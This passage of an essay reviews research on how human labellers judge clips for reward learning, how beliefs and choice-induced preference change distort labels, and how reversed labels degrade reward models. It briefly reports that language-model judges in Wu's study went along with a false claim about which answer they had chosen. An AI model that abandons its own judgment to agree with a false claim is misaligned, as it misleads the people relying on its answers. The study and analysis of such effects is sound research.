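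Each sum runs over the steps in the clip, and r_t is the reward at step t. (The full versions also have a noise parameter, and Dandekar and colleagues discount later steps.)

The usual choice, which Christiano and colleagues used, is partial return, where the person adds up the rewards inside the clip and ignores whatever would happen afterwards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people don't do this. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the total reward within its clip, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

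They propose regret instead, which measures how much the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. A\* is the advantage relative to the best policy, so it is zero for a perfect decision and negative for any other. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip works out as

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of r_t + V\*(end))

where V\* is the value of a situation if the system acts perfectly from then on. The regret score is minus this quantity. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than partial return did. They also proved that unlimited choices of this kind determine a reward function with the right optimal policies, which partial return does not guarantee. But people have to recognise good decisions when they see them, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise.

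Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret model but replace the best policy with π_belief, the policy the person expects the system to follow. Suppose someone thinks the car has a 40% chance of going over the cliff after the clip ends. To them, the rest of the cliff road is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1.

| How the person judges | Cliff clip | Safe clip | Chance of choosing the cliff clip |
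|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Belief-based, expecting a 40% chance of a fall | −4 | −2 | 12% |

(Both clips start at the same place, so the value of the start cancels. The last row leaves it out.)

All three people want the same things from the car, but they judge clips differently. If the software fits the wrong model, it will infer from their judgments that they want different things.

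### What a labeller ought to believe

Dandekar and colleagues show that labellers can cause worse results when they judge a decision on its merits and ignore the system's clumsiness. If the trained car will fall 40% of the time, a labeller who expects perfect driving teaches it to drive along the cliff for an average reward of −1, when the safe road would have given 1. Too much doubt also lowers the reward. If the car would have driven perfectly, a labeller who doubts it teaches it to take the safe road and get 1 instead of 3.

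They define an ideal belief by the policy it leads to. Given a fixed set of pairs, a policy could be trained on each possible labelling. An ideal belief would lead the labeller to give the labels that produce the best of these policies. With unlimited error-free labels and a system capable of perfect behaviour, the labeller should expect perfection, as in the regret model. If the system is limited, the labeller may do better to expect mistakes.

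They then bound the cost of a wrong belief:

J(learned) ≥ J(best) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is a policy's expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. J(best) is J for the policy trained on labels from someone with the ideal belief. δ is the labeller's error, relative to the ideal belief, about the value of one action in one situation.

Someone certain that the car won't fall values the cliff road at 3 when the ideal value is −1, so δ is 4. With γ at 0.9, the policy could be up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 worse than the best one. The actual loss in our example is 2 (if we treat these values as already discounted). The bound is loose because dividing by 1 − γ allows for a system that faces the misjudged choice at every step, forever. A car that faces it once, at the start, can lose at most 4 by the same proof.

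The theorem also requires single-step clips, labels without noise, a separate policy entry for every situation, and training that produces a deterministic policy consistent with every label. Dandekar and colleagues extend it to several errors by using only the largest δ, which seems too optimistic. A labeller who overrates the cliff road by 1.1 and underrates the safe road by 1.1 can reverse the ranking of the two roads when their values differ by 2. A safe bound would probably need to use twice the largest δ.

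They also tested the idea in a simulated 7 by 7 grid, where two deadly cliff squares lie between the start and the goal. The agent's behaviour contained a fixed amount of random error, ε, and a simulated labeller assumed an amount ε′. A larger ε means more random moves. Each cell shows the trained policy's average return over 20 runs:

| Error the labeller assumed | Agent's error 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
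|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief about the agent's error gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the agent's error was 0.1, a labeller who assumed no error did better than one who had it right. A larger mistake did not always give a worse result either. When the agent's error was 0.5, assuming 0.1 was worse than assuming 0. The experiment supports the view that assuming no error can make results worse when the agent is clumsy, but the advantage of an accurate belief at 0.3 was small, −3.70 against −4.07.

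### Raters who have just watched a crash

This matters in practice only if real people's labels depend on how capable they think the system is. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with a driving simulator and participants recruited through the website Prolific. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

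The researchers started with 259 people, excluded those who failed attention checks, and balanced the groups at 46 people each. For each person, they averaged only the answers the person was extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the researchers call small. If ties are ignored, a random person who saw the crash had about a 65% chance of answering more cautiously than a random person who saw the safe video. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

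People's choices between clips that contained no bad driving therefore depended on which of the two videos they had seen. The effect might be different in an ordinary labelling project. The researchers designed each pair to make people wonder what the car might do next, and told them that their answers would help improve the car, partly so that they would think about how a learner might behave. Someone told only to pick the better clip might think about this less. But a rater in a long project may see hundreds of failures instead of one.

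The study changed participants' expectations for an afternoon at most, and it gives no evidence that any of them came to want a different kind of car. [The next section](#) covers whether labelling can change tastes permanently.

### Twenty burnt pizzas

A person might compare a clip that ends as the system slides a pizza into the oven with a clip of a finished lasagne. If they judge by partial return, they give the pizza clip a value of zero because nobody has eaten anything yet. If they judge by beliefs, they value it like the promised pizza discussed earlier, at 4q − 1, where q is the probability that the system succeeds. They then prefer it to the lasagne only if q is above one half.

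Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for a person with no prior opinion, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By this rule, someone who has watched twenty pizzas burn should believe that q = 1/22, or about 5%. The pizza clip is then worth −0.82, and the person chooses it over the lasagne 14% of the time. It would take twenty good pizzas in a row to bring q back up to one half. A person who knows that the system is learning should forget its early failures faster than this, but someone who thinks of it as a bad cook may not.

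The 14% isn't necessarily a mistake. If the system will keep burning nine pizzas in ten whatever anyone does, a pizza attempt is worth −0.6 on average and the system should make lasagne. But if the right labels would lead to training that raises q to 0.9, the attempt is worth 2.6, and labels that steer the system to lasagne lose 1.6. The person's doubt may also be self-fulfilling, because a system that gets low scores for starting pizzas stops practising them.

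Under Dandekar and colleagues' definition, the ideal belief concerns what the system could do after training on the best possible labels. Yet they recommend showing labellers the current policy from time to time so that their beliefs keep up with it. In this kitchen, that would mean showing labellers another burnt pizza, which would make their beliefs more accurate about the current system but possibly less accurate about what it could become. Dandekar and colleagues also suggest telling labellers directly about the system's limits. The designer could likewise tell labellers if there is good reason to expect the burning to stop.

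### Teaching people how to answer

A designer can try to get people to answer in the way a formula assumes, instead of finding a formula that describes how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants judged clips of a delivery van in a simple grid game. The van usually lost a point for moving, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Hitting a sheep lost 50 points and ended the game. Everyone learned these values before giving any labels.

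In one experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. In the last, they changed only the question, so the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

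The table gives the percentage of labels that agreed with the target model, if we assume the person always picks the clip with the better score. Each group had 10 people in the training experiments, 9 in the question experiment, and around 40 in the display experiment.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
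| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Showing the quantity worked for both models, but in a real project nobody knows the true reward, so the software can't calculate it. Training also worked for both models in the original game, but training in regret no longer made a difference when people moved to a new game with a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these participants were tired. They rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. There was also less room to improve, because people already answered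 more like the regret model without any training.

Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. The labels moved significantly towards the regret model instead of the one the researchers intended. Wording can affect the labels, but it's hard to predict how.

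The changed labels usually led to better learned rewards too. The main exception was training in partial return, which led to worse learned rewards than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's known difficulty in determining the reward, even from people who follow the model faithfully.

These results need some caution. The significance tests treat individual labels as the data points, but in most of the experiments the labels came from only nine or ten people per group, so one person's unusual way of judging affects about fifty labels. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment for poor understanding or inattention.

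### Did the interventions leave people's wants alone?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their approach doesn't seek to change the person's underlying reward function, only how they use it to choose. In the three main experiments, each group's labels best fitted the model that the group had been steered towards. They argue that if the interventions had simply taught people more about the game's points, one group's labels should have fitted both models best. They still accept that some of the effect may have come from a better understanding of the points.

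A survey after the training provides further evidence. People taught to prefer the path with the higher score so far rated how often they agreed with this rule at 4.2 out of 7, where 7 meant always. Those taught the regret rule rated theirs 6.3. Yet in each group, about 75% of the labels followed the rule that group was taught. People can evidently apply a rule they doubt, which suggests that their answers changed more than their opinions did.

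But the reward function in this experiment was a list of points that the researchers had handed out earlier in the same session, and nobody had a personal attachment to coins or sheep. The results support the claim that labels can change while an assigned goal stays fixed, but they don't show whether being told for weeks how to judge dinner would change someone's taste in dinner.

For the cooking system, the designer can at least choose a question that suits the formula. "Which of these would you rather eat?" is about the finished dish, while "Which shows better cooking decisions?" may lead people to credit a sensible attempt that went wrong. Some may then pick a slightly burnt pizza over toast, and if the software treats this answer as based on partial return, it will infer that they like the taste of burnt pizza. Telling people that a system will learn from their answers can have a similar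 effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system the behaviour they wanted it to have.

### Separating goals from beliefs

A designer may be able to leave people's beliefs as they are and account for them in the fitting instead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

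score = the sum of r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_end)

The sum covers the rewards inside the clip, as in partial return. V(s_end) is how much reward the person expects after the clip, given where it ends. V may be completely wrong. The algorithm fits r and V together from the labels, then trains the system on r alone.

The algorithm can tell the two apart because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same situation, V cancels and the label depends only on the rewards. For example, comparing a finished pizza with a finished lasagne, each followed by a cleared table, gives the difference of 2 between their rewards. The algorithm can then work out V from clips that end in different situations. If the person chooses "pizza goes into the oven" over a finished lasagne only 17% of the time, the oven clip's low score has to come from V, which is −0.6, because nobody has eaten any pizza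 in that clip. The algorithm therefore still infers that the person likes pizza.

If the software assumed partial return, it would give a reward of −0.6 to putting a pizza in the oven and train the system not to start one. The opposite error, rewarding kneading itself, would train the system to knead dough all evening. With the bootstrapped return, the software can attribute the dough's appeal to V without rewarding kneading.

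Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach a corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so was too optimistic about the other corners. The two gave different labels, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the two clips in each pair ended in different places. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, that's 20 hours of work for a grid with 25 squares. Learning was much slower when the researchers made the person's expectations more extreme by multiplying V by up to 8, and faster when all the clips ended in the same place.

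The method is also fairly robust to how people judge clips. If they use partial return, the algorithm can set V to zero and still get the right rewards. If they use regret, the learned rewards still rank policies correctly as long as they understand how the world works. When they don't, none of the models Marklund and Van Roy considered reliably recovers their goals.

The belief-based model is closer to theirs than it looks. If actions have predictable results, and the person understands them but misjudges how the *system* will act, the advantages add up to

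sum of r_t + V(end) − V(start)

Two clips with the same start then differ by the same amount as in the bootstrapped model. The method could therefore recover the goals of a labeller who doubts the car's driving but knows what happens to a car that leaves the road.

### What the separation depends on

Marklund and Van Roy prove that r captures the person's goals if two axioms hold. One is that a reward function of situations and actions can express what the person wants over the long run. They also assume that the relevant situations are visible, so the method can't correct for something the person cares about but the recording doesn't show.

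The second axiom is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. They have to hold the same beliefs about the system and the world for every clip, and under those beliefs the early steps can't affect the very long run. Even then, the proof only shows what could be established with unlimited data that include every possible pair of clips again and again.

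This last condition is the hardest to meet in our kitchen example. If every pizza in the data burns, we can infer from the labels that the person expects little from a pizza in the oven and that a burnt one is worth −1, but not that a good one is worth 3, because no clip contains that reward. The method can't separate a low opinion of the cook from a low opinion of pizza until the person has been shown a good pizza.

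Assuming that the person's expectations stay fixed is also a problem, because each burnt pizza gives them a reason to expect less of the next. Marklund and Van Roy mention modelling a person who learns from the clips as a possible extension. A simple approach would be to fit a separate V for each week of labelling and a single r for all weeks. Growing distrust of the system could then lower the fitted V for pizzas in the oven without lowering the reward for pizza. However, each extra V needs its own labels, and using a single r assumes that the person's tastes don't change.

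When episodes are short enough to watch in full, it's easier to avoid the problem by letting both clips run until the table is clear. The person's expectations about the system then cancel out of the comparison, whatever they think of its cooking by then.

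## Judging whether ranking itself changes what people want

Hofstätter assumed that watching and ranking episodes leaves a person's preferences largely unchanged. Psychologists have tested something close to this since 1956, when Jack Brehm studied whether choosing between two things changes how much people like them. Later experiments mostly asked for one choice per item, whereas a rater may choose lasagne over toast hundreds of times. We can still learn from them whether answering "Which do you prefer?" can change the preference.

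### Rate, choose, rate again

In Brehm's method, the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, such as foods or posters. They then choose between two items that they rated about equally, and finally they rate everything again. According to Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, studies over the next half-century repeatedly found that the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's rating fell. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives:

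spread = (change in the chosen item's rating) − (change in the rejected item's rating)

One common explanation, cognitive dissonance theory, is that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that they like what they chose. Another, self-perception theory, is that people work out what they like partly from their own choices, mostly when they have little other evidence.

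Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the method could produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating are rarely liked equally. The choice reveals which one the person really prefers, and that item will tend to get the higher rating next time.

Suppose someone's true rating out of ten is 6 for lasagne and 5 for ravioli. Each rating they give is one point too low, right or one point too high, with equal probability. The experimenter uses the pair only if the first ratings match, which happens at 5 and 5 or at 6 and 6. These outcomes are equally likely, so both dishes have an average first rating of 5.5. The second ratings don't have to match, so they average 6 for lasagne and 5 for ravioli.

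If we treat rating points as units of utility, the person chooses lasagne 73% of the time. When they do, lasagne seems to have gained 0.5 points and ravioli to have lost 0.5, a spread of 1. When they choose ravioli, the other 27% of the time, the spread is −1. The average spread is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 points, although the person's tastes never changed.

With an easy choice, such as between dishes whose true ratings are 8 and 3, this doesn't happen, because the experimenter doesn't require matching first ratings and the choice reveals almost nothing new. Izuma and Murayama ran 10,000 simulations of an experiment with 10 people and 80 items, keeping every true preference fixed. Difficult choices produced a spread, but easy ones produced no noticeable one. Psychologists had taken this difference as a sign of dissonance, so the older studies are poor evidence that choosing changes preferences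 mainly when the options are nearly tied.

### Removing the flaw

Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates everything twice *before* choosing. A choice can't affect ratings that people have already given, so any spread in this group comes from the flaw. If choosing really added 0.1 to the chosen dish and took 0.1 from the rejected one, the lasagne and ravioli example would give these average spreads:

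| Order of tasks | Choosing changes nothing | Choosing changes both dishes by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, choose, rate | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Rate, rate, choose | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The effect of choosing is the difference in spread between the rows. When Chen and Risen ran the comparison, the control group showed a spread, and the group that made its choice after the first rating and before the second showed no significant extra spread. They then made the choice more important to participants and found a marginal difference (p = 0.06).

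Another solution is to make the choice meaningless without telling the participants. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

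Izuma and Murayama combined four results from studies that dealt with the flaw and found an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 results from the traditional method had found 0.61. If d is 0.26, a randomly chosen person from the experimental condition would show a larger spread than a randomly chosen person from the control condition about 57% of the time, compared with 67% if d is 0.61 and 50% if there is no effect.

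There are only four results, and none was significant on its own at the usual two-tailed 5% level. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman), a later meta-analysis of studies without the flaw, also supports a real effect. Holden (2013) disagrees in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, which reports an experiment where participants compared the items directly and showed no evidence of a change.

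Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical result is incorrect as stated. But Izuma and Murayama count three studies in which people showed a significant spread before they had made any choice, so the flaw Chen and Risen described is real even if their proof is wrong. Choosing probably does change preferences somewhat, but by much less than psychologists believed for fifty years.

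### Faces chosen at random

In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) used meaningless choices to find out what kind of choice has this effect. Participants rated 240 computer-generated faces from 1 to 8. The researchers then told them to expect two faces, shown for about a hundredth of a second, and to pick the one they preferred by intuition. The two faces shown were identical and had nothing to do with the test. Next, the screen showed two different faces that the participant had rated equally, with a frame around the one they had supposedly picked. Finally, participants rated all the faces again.

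The researchers varied the question between experiments. The table gives the average change in rating divided by the standard deviation of that change across participants. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Question | Participants | "Chosen" faces | Other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 20 | 0.78* | −0.25 |
| Which do you not prefer? | 20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Which do you prefer? (mixed with the next question) | 21 | 0.66* | 0.04 |
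| Which is rounder? | 21 | −0.20 | 0.37 |
| Which do you prefer? (then told that the choices were random) | 22 | 0.57* | −0.19 |

These figures are not comparable with the d of 0.26, which measures the difference between an experimental condition and a control condition.

People came to like a face more only if they thought they had picked it as the one they preferred. Ratings did not rise for faces picked for roundness, so selecting a face was not enough by itself. In the last experiment, the researchers explained the trick before the second ratings, and ratings of the chosen faces still rose, which makes it less likely that participants were just trying to look consistent. However, the chosen faces' advantage over the others was no longer significant at the 5% level.

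The rejected faces did not become significantly less attractive in any of the experiments. If the same is true of dinners, choosing lasagne makes it more attractive without making the alternatives less so. A rater who never sees pizza would then like lasagne more and pizza as much as before. This change would show up in the ordinary labels, because the rater would choose lasagne over toast more and more often.

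### How long the change lasts

A change that fades within minutes would hardly matter to a labelling project. Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, tracked how much people liked different smells over a week. Their first two experiments, with 41 and 35 students, used the free-choice paradigm. The gap in liking between chosen and rejected smells was still there a week later, and in the second experiment this held even for choices people had forgotten. However, Chen and Risen's objection applies to both experiments.

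The third experiment, with 23 usable participants, avoids this problem. After rating twenty odours, participants received twelve five-franc coins and had to pay one coin for exactly ten of the twenty odours that followed. They decided each time before they knew which odour was coming, so their decisions couldn't reveal which odours they liked. Among the odours each person had found unpleasant, ratings rose more for those they had paid for than for those they hadn't. The effect was significant the same day (p = 0.011) and a week later (p = 0.017), although participants could not identify the odours they had paid for better than chance.

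Coppin and colleagues conclude that the effect was stable over the week. But they report "no significant interaction" with a p-value below 0.001, which would mean that something did change, so either the number or the sentence must be wrong. We can still conclude that some effect remained after a week, but not that it was as large as before. Raters don't normally pay for what they judge, and people may try harder to like a bad smell that cost them five francs.

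Sharot and colleagues later reported that changes in people's ratings of holiday destinations lasted about three years. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this study had a good enough control. The control used choices that the same participants made three years after the first session, once they had finished rating, and they may have chosen with more care or less care than before. The study also did not report a significant difference between the early and late choices in how much ratings had changed over the three years.

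### From one choice to related ones

In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) propose that choosing an option changes how much we like its features, and so how much we like anything else that shares them. Choosing another dish could therefore change how much a person likes pizza, if the two share features. Their model represents a person's tastes as a point in a space of features, such as saltiness. The person tends to choose options near that point, and each choice moves the point in the direction that would have made that choice more likely.

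A simpler version, with a weight on each feature, lets us apply the idea to burnt pizza:

change in a weight = η × (1 − P) × (feature in chosen dish − feature in rejected dish)

Here P is how likely the person was to make the choice they made, and η sets how fast they learn. With the earlier weights of 3 for "pizza" and −4 for "burnt", the person chooses toast over burnt pizza with P = 0.73. The first time they choose toast, both weights fall by 0.27 × η, and each later fall is slightly smaller because P has risen. If η is 0.1, each weight has fallen by about 0.4 after twenty such choices. A good pizza is now worth 2.6, and the person chooses it over lasagne 83% of the time instead of 88%.

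The person would be making the same mistake as the reward model that split the blame for burning between "burnt" and "pizza". The change slows as toast becomes the more predictable choice, and it would take about 750 choices for pizza's weight to fall to the level of lasagne's. These numbers depend on the learning rate, which is invented. If pizza never appears, its weight doesn't change.

Hornsby and Love tested about a thousand people to see whether liking spreads to features in this way. Participants designed the front of a toy robot by choosing its eye colour and two other details. They then saw a second robot with all the details they had rejected. Both robots turned round to show random patterns on their backs. One pattern was on the participant's robot only, one was on the other robot only, and one was on both. Participants ranked the three patterns in each of ten such rounds.

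On average, participants liked the pattern from their own robot best and the one from the rejected robot least. Most of the effect was a dislike of the rejected robot's pattern. The effect size r was 0.38 between the shared pattern and the rejected robot's, but only 0.09 between the participant's own pattern and the shared one. This suggests that people might come to like pizza less, since it appears only on rejected dinners, although participants may have disliked the rejected robot's pattern because that robot was frowning and the experimenters had warned them that it didn't like their design.

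A second experiment, with 953 Americans after exclusions, looked at opinions people already held. Participants voted for one of two invented politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The candidate they chose then revealed a randomly assigned view on abortion, immigration or trade, and participants rated their own view from 1 to 100, with higher numbers being more right-wing.

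| Participants | Median if their candidate was left-wing on the issue | Median if he was right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 56 |
| Democrats | 31.5 | 40 |
| Republicans | 49.5 | 82 |

The difference for Democrats was not quite significant (p = 0.054). Since the candidate's beliefs were randomly assigned, Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply. But participants answered an on-screen question about how much they agreed with "your candidate" moments after voting for him, so some may have been expressing loyalty. Nobody measured their views before the vote or on a later day, so we can't tell whether any of them changed their minds about abortion.

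Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British supermarket shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. This is the closest evidence to real dinners, but it isn't an experiment, and shoppers with long runs of the same purchase may have liked the product most from the start.

### Liking what is familiar

People may also come to like lasagne just because they have seen so much of it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, after experiments that Robert Zajonc published in 1968. Hornsby and Love suggest that their model could account for it. They also mention nutrition research in which repeated exposure to an ingredient such as salt increased people's desire for it. That finding is about eating, so a rater who only watches clips of dinners may not react the same way.

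Coppin and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check. Participants had smelled each odour about four times before they rated it for the last time. The average pleasantness rating across all odours, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed by −0.06 in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and 0.09 in the third, so a few repetitions did very little. This is a weak test because the experiments had no odours that people smelled only at the beginning and the end for comparison, and because a labelling project might show lasagne hundreds of times.

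A person could come to like familiar dishes more without liking unfamiliar ones less, but pizza's lead would still shrink. If familiarity added 0.5 to both lasagne and toast, the gap between pizza and lasagne would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the person would choose pizza over lasagne 82% of the time. Lasagne would still beat toast 73% of the time, so the ordinary labels wouldn't reveal the change.

### Labellers who miss a swap

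*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to a real labelling project. Wu hired 50 people through Prolific to compare twenty pairs of chatbot answers each. After some of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had *rejected*, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people did not object to any.

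One participant chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

Psychologists call this choice blindness. It seems to suggest that raters don't know what they want, but missing a swap is different from changing a preference. Wu's classification of the 200 explanations shows why:

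| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave vague reasons that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In a third of the cases, the participant seemed to remember what they had liked about their original choice and didn't mention the mistake. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the swapped answer. AI raters classified the explanations, and Wu checked the results by hand. The swap also came after participants had clicked on their choice, so it didn't affect the original labels, and ordinary labelling projects don't swap answers at all.

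Wu goes further, writing that choice blindness "does not merely hide preferences; it *changes* them". The experiment can't support this, because participants never compared the same answers again. Wu lists such a retest as future work. The claim depends on earlier studies by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. According to Wu, one study found that swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and another found that secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

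Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tested how long such a change lasts. Thirty-two people in Singapore chose the more attractive of two faces, twenty times. They explained ten of these choices, and for five of those the screen showed the face they had rejected. They objected to 17% of the swaps. Later that day they rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again online about 16 days later. The table shows how much more attractive they found the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

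| After the choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining a choice shifted ratings in favour of whichever face people had explained choosing. Two weeks later the differences had disappeared. Even on the first day, people preferred the face they had really chosen, by 0.38 on average, so the swap had weakened the preference without reversing it. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect. But if the effect of a deliberate deception wears off within two weeks, ordinary labelling without any deception seems unlikely to have a greater effect through the same mechanism.

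### Training on swapped labels

Wu also tested what happens when wrong answers get into the data. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset of chatbot responses released by the AI company Anthropic, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

The average margin by which the smaller model scored preferred answers above rejected ones halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's margin halved at 33%. Accuracy, or how often the model put the right answer first, was much less sensitive to wrong labels. For the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

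The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the difference. If the true probability of choosing pizza over lasagne is P and a share s of the labels gets reversed, the data will show

(1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P)

With P at 0.88 and s at 0.3, this is 0.65. The fitted gap between pizza and lasagne shrinks from 2 to 0.63, but pizza stays ahead. Random reversals wouldn't change the order unless they affected at least half the labels.

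Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by how close they were. When Wu reversed the pairs with the clearest winners, the smaller model and one trained on clean labels disagreed on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the closest pairs raised this to 40%, almost as high as the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random. Wu argues that this makes choice blindness especially harmful, because people are most likely to accept a swap when a pair is close.

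The evidence for that last step comes from AI judges, not people. When Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had chosen the other answer, the models were more likely to go along with it if their original preference was "weak". Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset, which is a crude measure of preference strength. Similarly, Taya and colleagues found that people who were more certain of a choice were more likely to notice when it changed, but only among participants who had already caught one swap.

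A reward model trained on reversed labels could also do harm without appearing faulty. Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, a model trained on clean labels scored the picks no higher than random ones, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

Wu's experiment is about labels that fail to match what people want, so none of this models a preference shift. If a person really has come to prefer lasagne, every label they give may be honest, and the reward model will be right to rank lasagne first.

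### Strong preferences and weak ones

Dissonance and self-perception theory predict that choosing should change preferences most when two options are nearly tied, but the better-designed experiments rarely test this. Nakamura and Kawabata analysed only faces that people had rated equally, and Coppin and colleagues' third experiment did not vary how close the options were. The Republicans in Hornsby and Love's experiment moved a long way on abortion, an issue many people feel strongly about, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who moved were the ones with strong views.

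Even if a change is the same size for everyone, it is more likely to reverse a weak preference than a strong one. Suppose one person values pizza at 3, as before, and another values it at 1.2, while both value lasagne at 1 and toast at 0. The table shows the effect of a change of 0.4. This figure is invented because these experiments don't report changes on this scale.

| What happened | Lasagne over toast | Pizza over lasagne (strong preference) | Pizza over lasagne (weak preference) |
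|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 88% | 55% |
| Choosing lasagne made it more attractive | 80% | 83% | 45% |
| Lasagne and toast became familiar | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Rejecting burnt pizza made pizza less attractive | 73% | 83% | 45% |

The person with the weak preference now slightly prefers lasagne, but by their original utilities, they lose only 0.2 by getting it instead of pizza. The person with the strong preference would lose 2, but a change would have to be five times as large to bring lasagne level with pizza. Hofstätter's presumption therefore holds up fairly well against the evidence on *choosing* when preferences are strong. It is less secure when they are weak, but mistakes about weak preferences matter less.

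Losing access to an option may change what people want more than choosing between other options does. Izuma and Murayama describe a 1999 study by Sonja Lyubomirsky and Lee Ross, who asked high school seniors to evaluate the colleges they had applied to. After a college rejected them, the students thought less of it, and happy students lowered their opinion more than unhappy ones. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, because the college made the decision. The students' reaction looks a lot like that of Elster's fox. However, a rejection is a personal slight as well as a lost option, and the students never got a late offer that would have shown whether they still wanted to go.

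None of the experiments described here hid an option while people made choices and then offered it to them. An experimenter could test this directly by having one group rank lasagne and toast for several weeks while another group ranks lasagne, toast and well-made pizza. Both groups would then choose between the same finished pizza and the same lasagne. If the first group chose pizza less often, the experimenter would still have to find out whether that group had lost their taste for pizza or the second group had gained one.

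## Checking a labelling project for preference shift

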